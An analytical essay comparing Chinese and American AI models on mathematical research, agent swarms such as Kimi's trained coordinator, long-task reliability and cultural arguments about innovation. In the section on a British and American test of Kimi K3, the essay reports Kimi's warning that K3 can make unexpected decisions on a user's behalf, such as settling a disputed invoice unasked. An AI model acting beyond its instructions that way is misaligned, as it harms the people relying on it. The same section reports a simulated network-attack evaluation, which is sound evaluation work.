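ByteDance chose to check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. A small program at Lean's core checks every step. If the Lean version of the theorem matches its intended meaning, a proof that Lean accepts is correct. But translating proofs into Lean is laborious because it requires details that a mathematician would skip.

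ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) first writes lemmas, smaller results used to prove the main theorem. The proof checker Lean checks each lemma separately, so the model can keep the ones that hold and use the error messages to repair the others. In training, the model received a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for anything else.

On very hard problems, Seed-Prover proposes about 5,000 guesses about the problem before it plans a solution. If the problem is about an unknown function, for example, it might guess that the function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each guess. After several days it has a few thousand facts, and it picks the most useful ones for the main proof. This involves choosing questions, though only small ones that serve a goal somebody else has set. With help from a separate geometry program, Seed-Prover solved five of the six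 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The next version, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses Lean throughout. It adds a model that turns a proof in ordinary language into a Lean outline with gaps, which the prover then fills. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam within nine hours, using at most 40 Nvidia H20 chip-days of computing per problem. The problems were new, so leaked answers can't explain the result.

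Seed-Prover 1.5's scores fall as the mathematics gets closer to research. It solved 88 per cent of a large set of Putnam problems and 80 of 100 problems at graduate level, but only 33 of 100 at the level of doctoral exams or beyond. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in Lean's library of known mathematics. They see a deeper obstacle in the fact that research usually advances by combining ideas from many papers, which the solver has to find first, whereas contest problems are designed so that nobody needs to have read a particular paper. They acknowledged in December 2025 that their systems were still some distance from helping with important open problems.

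### Who has solved open problems?

ByteDance tried Seed-Prover 1.5 on Erdős's problems, of which he left more than a thousand. It solved 15, which Chen and colleagues describe as relatively simple. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists one of them, number 728, among the problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, and calls it open but minor. If ByteDance's Lean version states the same problem, a Chinese model solved it about a month before GPT-5.2 Pro. That is uncertain, because Lean versions differ in strength and some are much easier than what Erdős had in mind.

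Open problems are not always difficult. Another problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved that month, number 397, turned out to have appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

American models soon did much more. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers on it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Nothing on ByteDance's list is comparable to either result, though the list is five to ten months older than these results.

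Researchers in China have used AI to solve recognised open problems in mathematics, but with an American model. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rethlas, a system developed largely at Peking University. One agent writes a proof and another looks for errors, and both can search 13.6 million mathematical statements taken from research papers. Rethlas settled an algebra question that D. D. Anderson asked in 2014, and a companion system called Archon translated the proof into Lean and filled its gaps. *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight solved problems, including Anderson's, and human experts checked all the solutions.

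In Ju and colleagues' experiments, both agents in Rethlas ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Chinese researchers still contributed a good deal. On another algebra question, Rethlas found a proof where GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer model used through OpenAI's website, gave a completely wrong one. Rethlas is therefore evidence that people in China can build good research systems, but it provides almost no evidence about Chinese models.

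Rethlas also gives some support to ByteDance's view that research depends on finding the right papers, because its search engine found an older theorem that was crucial to answering Anderson's question. But Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave American models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult and found no improvement. His test used conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which need less specialised background than Anderson's branch of algebra. The importance of the literature probably varies by field.

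### How often do models succeed?

Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve, so nobody can calculate a success rate. To measure one, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and hard enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

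An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, some with bigger budgets. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. One of the three was Erdős's question from 1931, and the solution showed that he was wrong, since for any fraction of the power of two, there are sets whose largest number falls below it.

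Models do far better on open problems that few people have worked on. Adamczewski's 492 conjectures came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and Zhi-Wei Sun of Nanjing University proposed 37 per cent of them. With a budget of up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 settled 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22 per cent. Each success cost between $6 and $10 on average.

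Many such successes require little originality. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Another copy of the same model reviewed these and accepted 84 per cent, but no human expert checked them. In the first two of three rounds, about 60 per cent of the accepted counterexamples were standard objects that any specialist would try early. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and the mathematicians who made that conjecture had probably forgotten to exclude it. The third round used a stronger model, which produced less obvious constructions.

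### Kimi K3 on FrontierMath

Adamczewski and Bloom tested no Chinese model, so a direct comparison on hard mathematics has to use problems with known answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the hardest tier, has 43 problems, and Epoch keeps 41 of them private.

Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent of Tier 4, or roughly 16 problems, according to Epoch data reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90 per cent. In the same week, K3 came first in a ranking of web page code, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631.

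K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in Epoch's early results. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5.2 Pro only 31 per cent, but that score was on the original set of problems. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and removed seven problems from Tier 4, so the 31 and 39 per cent scores aren't comparable.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to some of the problems, but there is no sign that this helped GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that it didn't. A fairer objection is that OpenAI's Pro models are expensive versions that do more computation per answer, so K3 was compared with a stronger system than an ordinary model from the previous winter.

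K3 is still weaker on FrontierMath than its lag of about five months on Epoch's overall index would predict. A program marks FrontierMath, as it would a school contest, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the reason. Moonshot may have prioritised coding and agents over advanced mathematics. ByteDance's explanation also fits, because these problems require knowledge scattered through the research literature.

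### Research in AI and the natural sciences

K3 does much better at writing kernels, the small programs that tell a graphics chip how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. On KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast kernels, scaling01 puts K3 at the frontier alongside Fable 5. AI researchers need this skill every day. They test a new model design in a series of experiments, and ordinary software leaves much of the chip's power unused, so a model that writes good kernels saves them time and money.

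KernelBench resembles research in that nobody knows the fastest possible kernel, so a model may find one that no engineer has written. But the goal is fixed. The new kernel must give the same results as the old one in less time, and a computer can measure both. PostTrainBench is closer to a whole research project, since an agent has to improve a small model by training it further. scaling01 used a PostTrainBench result to calculate K3's overall ability but does not give the score separately. Even a very good score would not show whether K3 could come up with an idea like GRPO or delta attention, or recognise that the idea was worth a large training run.

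In the natural sciences, written tests hardly distinguish the models. FrontierScience combines olympiad problems with doctoral-level, open-ended tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Yet when CAISI used it, the small GPT-5.4 mini did as well as DeepSeek's V4 Pro and came within five points of GPT-5.5.

Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max found a new coolant is more serious, because the company says experiments confirmed it. The answer was unknown, though chip cooling was a familiar problem. How impressive the result is depends on the kind of details that Tao finds missing in mathematics. It would be remarkable if the model proposed only one molecule and it worked, but if chemists picked the promising ones from 500 proposals, the model would be a useful search tool and much of the judgement would have been theirs. The result's importance also depends on how the new molecule compares with existing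 coolants.

### Late, or missing something?

This evidence may mean that research ability comes with general ability, and that Chinese models will have it some months after American ones. The American record supports this. OpenAI's models went from minor Erdős problems in January 2026 to the unit distance conjecture in May and local smoothing in October, as their general ability improved. Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, only the newest solved anything. Research ability can go from hard to detect to obvious within one generation of models, in which case models half a year behind would seem to lack it altogether.

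A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, so its odds on each were about 1 to 33. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times V4's. Suppose a Chinese model trails Astra by the same factor. Its odds on each conjecture would be about 1 to 400, and it would have an 84 per cent chance of solving none. This assumes the conjectures are equally hard, which they aren't, but a score of zero would not prove that something is missing.

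Timing also makes the lack of a famous Chinese result weaker evidence that Chinese models can't do original research. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that they lagged by six and a half months. At that lag, a Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's unit distance result would not have been due until early December. The wait could reasonably be longer, because OpenAI used a model it had not released.

On the other reading, research needs something that training on exams does not supply, such as a command of the literature or a sense of which approach is worth another week of work. K3's poor results on FrontierMath support this reading, as do the larger gaps on held-out tests. So does ByteDance's system, which won almost every point in a contest but struggled with doctoral problems. But American laboratories also rely heavily on checkable tasks, and their models still progressed to research. Those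 laboratories may have added something that Chinese ones lack, or they may simply have trained bigger models on more varied work.

Both readings may also be right, but about different kinds of research. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* noted that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had so far applied known techniques, and that building new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step. Chinese models could catch up at applying known techniques within months but remain unable to build new theory for much longer.

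Adamczewski's sequence conjectures would distinguish between the readings better than the famous problems do, because American models settle enough of the conjectures for differences to show. On Epoch's index, scaling01 placed K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, slightly below GPT-5.5. If research ability follows general ability, K3 should settle somewhat fewer of the conjectures than GPT-5.5, which settled 26 per cent. A score of 5 per cent would suggest that K3's general ability doesn't carry over to research. Rethlas allows another test because its code is public. Researchers could run it once with GPT-5.4 and once with a Chinese model of similar general ability, on problems that neither has seen, and any difference would be due to the model.

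Testing whether a model can choose good questions is harder. Mathematicians could judge conjectures without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them, or wait a few years to see which ones others take up. If a Chinese model did well on such a test, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics, even if the model couldn't yet prove its own conjectures.

Until somebody runs such tests, the lack of a result doesn't show that Chinese models are incapable of original research. A company may keep a discovery secret because it is commercially valuable, or because the model behind it isn't ready for release. Astra's five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing, which a laboratory short of chips may prefer to spend on its next model. Perhaps few people have tried. Chinese mathematicians chose an American model for Rethlas, which may reflect its quality or just the convenience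 of OpenAI's agent software. Cost is a weak explanation in the case of the sequence conjectures, since a full run at $50 per conjecture would cost no more than $24,600. Others besides Moonshot could do that run, because K3's weights are public.

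## Can Chinese AI do the work of a whole organisation?

A model can be good at every task in an insurance office and still be unable to run the office, because the tasks depend on one another. So even if Chinese models are best at executing tasks, they may not be able to run an insurance office, although the work takes few original ideas.

Agents running the office would have to work for long periods without a serious mistake. They would have to divide jobs between them, because one model can process only a limited amount of text at once. They would also need a shared record, so that the agent paying a claim can look up the assessing agent's decision. A person or program would have to check the results before any mistakes caused harm. The office would also need enough computing power to run many copies of the model at once. Of these requirements, Chinese developers have been most open about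 how their agents divide jobs.

### How Kimi splits a job among agents

Moonshot introduced agent swarms with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a swarm as a system in which a coordinator plans the job, creates sub-agents while the job is running and combines their results. The sub-agents work in parallel and can have different roles, tools and models. The coordinator decides how many sub-agents to create and what each should do, whereas in older systems a programmer fixed the team in advance. K2.5 could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. K2.6, released in April, raised the limits to 300 and 4,000. In a demonstration described in Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, 300 sub-agents looked up the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 subjects.

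Training a coordinator is difficult because the only clear signal comes at the end of the job. If the final answer is wrong, perhaps one sub-agent out of 50 made a mistake, or perhaps the coordinator gave them bad instructions. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot avoids this problem by freezing the sub-agents. Their weights stay fixed during training, and reinforcement learning changes only the coordinator, which has to learn to get good results from the helpers it has. To save computing power, Moonshot starts with small models as helpers and moves to larger ones later. The coordinator's reward has three parts:

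reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

The first part rewards delegation because an untrained coordinator tends to do everything itself, so training would never show whether delegating works better. A coordinator rewarded only for delegating would soon learn to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that the sub-agents finish. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the coordinator is rewarded only for the final result.

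Moonshot also limits how long a job may take, measured in "critical steps". At each stage, it counts the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the coordinator takes one step to hand out three subtasks, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage takes 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 steps in all. Adding five more sub-agents with short subtasks would not reduce the total, but splitting the longest subtask into halves of 20 steps would reduce it to 21. The coordinator therefore learns to look for the slowest part of a job and divide it.

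Each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and sends only its conclusions to the coordinator, so the swarm can handle far more text than one model can read. But the coordinator doesn't see how a sub-agent reached its conclusion, so it may easily pass on a mistake that was stated confidently. Two sub-agents writing different chapters of a report could also define the same term differently without either noticing. Human offices have this problem too, but their staff talk to each other and remember past misunderstandings.

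*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, calls Moonshot's K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained coordinator, but says outsiders cannot reproduce the training from what Moonshot has released. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users create sub-agents, but its documentation doesn't show that Anthropic trained a coordinator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot may therefore have been early to train one this way, although its report cites Anthropic's earlier work on multi-agent systems, and American laboratories may do the same without publishing it.

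Moonshot tested the swarm on two public benchmarks of web research and on one of its own. BrowseComp tests finding obscure facts, and WideSearch tests compiling large tables of facts from many sites. The in-house benchmark adds downloading files in bulk, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts. The scores below come from the K2.5 report and the table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*.

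| Test | K2.5, one agent | K2.5 swarm | K2.6, one agent | K2.6 swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 (74.9 if it discards old notes) | 78.4 | 83.2 (discarding old notes) | 86.3 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 80.8 | not given |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | not given | not given |

Moonshot advertises that K2.5 gains 17.8 points on BrowseComp, from 60.6 to 78.4, when a swarm of agents replaces a single agent. But the single agent scores 74.9 if it can simply discard its old notes when its memory fills up, which cuts the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. For K2.6 the lead is 3.1 points. Three months of work on the model itself improved results more than the swarm did, since a single K2.6 agent beat the K2.5 swarm on both public tests. The swarm gained 16.7 points on the in-house benchmark, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward splitting the work.

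The swarm's advantage in speed is much larger. On WideSearch it reached a given score three to four and a half times faster than a single agent. As the target score rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the single agent's running time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's stayed low. But most of the jobs in Moonshot's demonstrations split into many separate tasks, rather than a long series of steps that depend on one another. If one sub-agent gets a YouTube creator wrong, the other 299 can carry on. In an insurance office, by contrast, a wrong decision about whether a policy covers flooding affects the letter, the payment and the accounts.

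### How long can a model keep going?

Moonshot also reports long runs by single agents. K2.6 worked for over 12 hours on software that runs a small language model on a Mac, used its tools more than 4,000 times, and made the program about 13 times faster. In another run, it spent 13 hours rewriting parts of a financial trading engine. One of Moonshot's engineering teams left a K2.6 agent to monitor its systems and deal with faults for five days. In July, according to Kimi, K3 used free design software to design a chip that runs a very small language model built like K3, all in a single 48-hour run.

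The chip is impressive as sustained work because the model had to design, improve and verify it without losing track. But the chip itself is modest. K3 used a library of standard parts for 45-nanometre circuits, a technology many years old, and the reported speed of 8,700 tokens a second comes from a simulation. Design software also helps an agent stay on course by showing at every stage whether signals arrive in time and whether the circuit fits, whereas a manager who approves a bad contract may not find out for a year.

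A developer chooses which of these runs to publish, and Moonshot doesn't report how many others failed. On the day K3 launched, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early scores and popular demonstrations might exaggerate the model's reliability.

Moonshot's own figures include a measure of reliability. On Claw Eval, a test for agents, K2.6 solved 80.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 62.3 per cent all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.4 and 70.4, so it could solve only slightly more of the tasks but was clearly more dependable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 per cent of the tasks all three times and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.8 per cent, both slightly less than K2.6, so this isn't a general gap between Chinese and American models.

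An agent can run for a long time without being able to do long tasks. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, so running for 12 hours doesn't give an agent a 12-hour horizon. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task either, because a thousand people could solve them separately in an hour. By that standard, much of the work in swarm demonstrations consists of many short tasks.

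METR has published time horizons for few Chinese models. It added DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and some Qwen models in the first half of 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Over the next six months it added several American models but no Chinese ones. One obstacle is that before METR can test an open model, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because METR keeps its tasks private, stores nothing.

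A rough estimate of Chinese models' time horizons is still possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind on this measure, as they are across many other tests, their horizon should be shorter by a factor of 2^(6.5/3.6), or about 3.5. That would put them at nearly eight hours, or about a day's work, compared with most of a week's for the best public models. Even a 27-hour horizon is weak evidence that a model could run an office, because METR compares models with people who are new to the job, on tidy tasks with clear success criteria, and notes that agents do worse on messier ones.

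K3's scores suggest that the Chinese disadvantage may be smaller in long programming jobs. On SWE Marathon, K3 scored 42 per cent in Moonshot's tests, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 40, GPT-5.6 Sol at 39 and Claude Fable 5 at 35. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, scored 13. Moonshot ran most of these tests itself, and the margin over Opus and Sol is small, but K3 at least matched its American rivals on the longest coding tasks on the list.

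The results for office work are less favourable. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's rating of models' work on professional tasks, K3 had 1,668 points and Fable 5 had 1,760. If the usual chess-rating formula applies, a judge would prefer K3's work to Fable's about 37 per cent of the time. In one ranking from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a group of tests of professional work in fields such as tax and healthcare, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4 per cent, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 20.3 and K3 13.4. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 22 and the older GPT-6 Sol 17.1. The two best Chinese models were thus about level with GPT-6.1 Sol, but all three failed nearly four tasks in five.

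### The British and American test of K3

The best independent evidence on a long chain of dependent steps comes from a test of hacking. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

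| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

Small differences in reliability at each step become large differences over 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain with probability p³². K3 finishes one run in ten, which gives p ≈ 0.93, or about 7 failures per 100 steps. The best American models finish six or seven runs in ten, which puts p between 0.98 and 0.99, or between 1 and 2 failures per 100 steps. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in a short conversation. On a chain of 100 steps, the American models would still finish between 20 and 33 per cent of the time, and K3 less than once in a thousand attempts.

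The assumption of independence is clearly wrong. On average, a model that succeeds at every step with probability 0.93 and stops at its first failure would complete about 12 steps, but K3 reached step 17. It must have got through many steps quite reliably and then become stuck at a few hard ones. An agent can also retry a step and use what it learned earlier in the run. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate of anything from under 1 to over 40 per cent.

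It matters whether K3 fails because it makes random slips or because it lacks a skill. A longer run would contain more slips, but a second agent could catch them. A missing skill stops K3 however often it tries, but only in jobs that need that skill.

K3 probably lacked skills specific to hacking. It also trailed on a separate test of single hacking problems, scoring 32 per cent against 76 per cent for the leading American models, so its disadvantage doesn't depend on the length of the chain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have got plenty of ordinary programming but very little advanced hacking. The institutes tested the American models with such blocks switched off.

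Longer tasks do seem to increase the lag, though. Clark reports the British institute's findings on GLM-5.2, which on short, narrow hacking tasks came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older. On the 32-step attack it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Both tests involve hacking, so the extra two months or so probably come from having to combine many skills in one run. That is a real handicap, but a much smaller one than K3's result alone suggests.

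The simulated network was also easier than a real one, since nobody defended it and the agent wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. Such mistakes have consequences in a real company, and Kimi warns that K3 can be too eager and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. The company advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the instructions. This eagerness may raise the score in a coding contest, but in an accounts department it could lead an agent to settle a disputed invoice if it hasn't been told to wait.

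### Agents in Chinese companies

The Chinese government wants companies to use AI agents, whether or not the agents can yet run an office. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out a policy called "AI Plus" to bring AI into industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The policy aims for the penetration rate of smart devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

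These targets do not prove that China is ahead in putting AI to work, though they are sometimes treated as proof. Qian argues that stories about Chinese advantages in AI often mistake ambitions for achievements and examples for the whole landscape, and it is easy to make both mistakes about AI Plus. The 70 per cent target is for 2027, so it is still an ambition. Its wording also puts agents in the same category as smart devices, so a country could get close to 70 per cent mainly by buying new phones and cars.

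In both China and the United States, surveys of how many firms "use AI" count a firm where one clerk translates emails with a chatbot the same as a firm where AI agents handle most insurance claims. Comparing the two countries on organisation-scale AI would require knowing how many hours of work agents finish without a person stepping in, and how often somebody has to redo that work. Neither government appears to collect such figures, so confident statements that Chinese companies lead or trail in the use of agents rest mostly on anecdotes.

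Some of the most detailed anecdotes come from the AI developers. Besides its five-day engineering agent, Moonshot says it uses a team of K2.6 agents for marketing, with separate agents for demonstrations, benchmark material, social media and videos. K2.6 coordinates them, and people work alongside them. However, AI developers are unusual companies because their staff know the models' weaknesses and can fix a problem in the model or report it to a colleague.

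*Eight Days in China* describes White's visits to nine Chinese AI companies in April 2026. None of the engineers, founders and investors he spoke to presented agents as a way to replace colleagues. They talked about letting each person do more, or about leaving a big company to start a small one. They may have been more tactful with a foreign guest than they would be in a budget meeting, and White spoke to the builders of agents rather than to the banks and factories that might buy them. Still, if developers think this way, they will tend to build assistants for individual workers, and giving everyone an excellent assistant doesn't necessarily automate the organisation.

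Agents also face economic obstacles in Chinese offices. Chinese companies have long spent much less on business software than American ones, so agent developers have fewer existing budgets to draw on. Labour is also cheaper, which reduces what an agent can save. Suppose a job takes 100 million tokens, of which 2 million are output, and the system has recently processed 90 per cent of the input. At the prices Kimi announced for K3, the job costs about $86. To pay for itself, the agent would have to save a little over two hours of work by someone who costs $40 an hour, or almost 11 hours by someone who costs $8. These wages are only illustrative, but whenever labour costs a fifth as much, the agent has to save five times as many hours.

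State-owned companies have further reasons for caution. The government expects them to provide stable jobs, and a manager's standing may depend partly on the size of their staff. Managers can satisfy AI Plus by giving their staff AI assistants, and gain little from replacing them with AI.

Cheap labour may help Chinese companies in another way, though. Agents that make mistakes need people to check them, and checking costs less where wages are lower. A Chinese firm could afford to have a clerk check every claim that an agent has assessed, while an American firm with the same agent might check one in ten. The Chinese firm would then have many employees as well as many agents, which may work better for now than a company run by AI.

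Running all these agents takes chips, which Chinese developers are short of. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Swarms make the shortage worse because they run many copies at once to save time. Moonshot warns customers that a swarm uses far more of their allowance than a single agent does.

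### Can good deployment make up for a weaker model?

Some people expect China to do well in AI even if its models stay behind, because they think its companies will use them faster and more cleverly. This is reasonable in principle, since factories have often made good products with second-best machines by organising the work well and inspecting the results. For agents, the equivalent methods are trying several times, checking every step and using many cheap models.

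In theory, a model can make up for a low success rate by trying several times. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten runs, so ten runs should give at least one success 65 per cent of the time, about the same as a single run by the best American models. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the formula to METR's data and finds that in most of the pairs compared, two attempts by a Chinese model match one by the leading American model of the time. Chinese models are often cheap enough to run several times. GLM-5.2, for example, cost less than a tenth as much to run as Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times.

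The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's results contradict this. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A model that behaved this way and succeeded half the time on the inconsistent tasks would solve half of all tasks in one attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve 75 per cent within two attempts, but it would actually solve 1/3 + 1/3 × 3/4, or about 58 per cent. With unlimited attempts, it could solve at most two-thirds.

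Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one was right and the failed ones do no damage. Programmers can run a repair ten times in a separate copy of the software and keep the version that passes the tests. An insurance office can't try out ten payments on a claim this way, because each one would send out real money. Repetition is therefore most useful for the kind of tasks Chinese models already do well, and least useful for actions in the outside world, which an organisation takes throughout the day.

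Checking each step is more promising. K3's implied failure rate is 7 per cent per step. If a checker caught nine in ten mistakes and the agent then corrected them, the failure rate would drop to 0.7 per cent, and the chance of finishing 32 steps would rise from 10 to 80 per cent. That is better than the best American models managed without a checker. This calculation overstates the benefit, because K3 seems to have failed largely at a few steps that were too hard for it, and catching a mistake doesn't help if the agent can't correct it. But in routine office work, where most mistakes are slips, the gain could be large.

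American companies can use a checker too, and with the same one their best models would finish between 95 and 97 per cent of the time. Using the checker would cut the American lead from 50 or 60 percentage points to about 15. Many customers would accept that gap for a much lower price. Others would not, because an office that loses track of one claim in five will need a person to follow every claim.

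A lasting Chinese advantage would require Chinese companies to be better at deployment than American ones, and there is little evidence that they are. Moonshot's swarm is well engineered, but Moonshot has published the main ideas, and the swarm's coordinator could assign subtasks to an American model as easily as to a Chinese one. American companies can also download K3 for the work it does cheaply and use a stronger model for the hard steps. Chinese companies have much less freedom to combine models this way because Anthropic and OpenAI don't serve China.

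## Do schooling, culture and research institutions favour execution over invention?

Chinese laboratories have found new methods but haven't yet started a new paradigm. Many people in China and abroad think this has to do with how Chinese schools, companies and universities teach people to work. More chips and money will solve the problem if the laboratories lack nothing else, but habits and career rules could outlast the shortage.

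### The cultural argument

More than ten million people a year take the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. Their scores largely decide which university admits them, so they spend years practising questions with known answers. They earn no marks for exploring problems of their own. The top scorers go to the best universities, where AI laboratories recruit. On this view, China selects its researchers for skill at solving problems that other people have chosen.

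Michael Wade and Amanda Bris predicted in IMD's *The Chinese AI innovation chasm* (about 2018) that Chinese AI would plateau for lack of innovative people. They argued that the gaokao rewards memorising and that Chinese workers obey their superiors and fear losing face. They also thought it unlikely that Chinese companies could make up for this with many fast, small improvements, as Tencent had done with WeChat. The prediction has failed, since Chinese models are now only months behind American ones. The article also treats obedience almost as a national trait, which can't explain why people with the same upbringing work differently for different employers.

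Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, makes a more careful argument in a 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. Joseph Needham, a British historian of science, asked why modern science arose in Europe when China had for centuries been better at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Huang agrees with Wu Guosheng of Tsinghua University that Chinese culture had a very strong tradition of learning for practical use but lacked one of seeking knowledge for its own sake. He believes this still affects what motivates researchers, and that it makes China weak at going "from 0 to 1", or creating something new, and strong at going "from 1 to 10", or improving it and bringing it to market. He doesn't consider the second skill inferior, and he advises the government to create demand for AI in hospitals,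 schools and state-owned companies rather than overspend on basic research.

The economist Justin Yifu Lin answers Needham's question differently. He blames the imperial civil service exams, which rewarded ambitious people for studying whatever the examiners tested. If Lin is right, people may work differently soon after the rewards change, whereas the values Wu sees as the obstacle may take generations to change.

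The history of AI doesn't fit well with Huang's claim that original knowledge generally comes from a sustained, disinterested search for truth. The Google researchers who designed the transformer were trying to improve machine translation, and OpenAI already had a popular product to sell when it released o1. A practical aim evidently doesn't prevent people from starting a new paradigm. Huang's advice could also make his diagnosis come true, because a country that neglects basic research will probably make few basic discoveries.

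Chinese researchers' own accounts of their industry are harder to dismiss. At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said that people in China still prefer safer problems. According to ChinaTalk, his example of a safe problem was pre-training, which is very hard, but others have shown that it works, so Chinese teams are confident they can master it within months. By contrast, nobody knows how to give a model long-term memory, or whether it is possible, and Yao thought China might not have enough people willing to take such bets. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team made a similar point about investors. Rich Americans put money into early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, he said, while rich Chinese people would have preferred something safe. He gave a Chinese company a 20 per cent chance of leading the world in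 AI within three to five years, and called that very optimistic.

Neither described a fixed national character. Yao blamed the economy and the business environment as well as culture, and suspected that much of the difference arose because OpenAI had started this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023. He also said that American laboratories may differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. Lin Junyang saw a growing willingness to take risks among younger colleagues. Z.ai's Tang Jie agreed and, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, wanted the government to ease the pressure on start-ups so that clever people could spend more time on real innovation.

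The cultural argument applies to the people who build the models, not to the models themselves. An engineer's schooling can affect a model only through the engineer's decisions, such as which tasks to train it on and which experiments to try. American laboratories also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so its resemblance to preparing for the gaokao doesn't set Chinese models apart.

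### Why the same habits help to build large models

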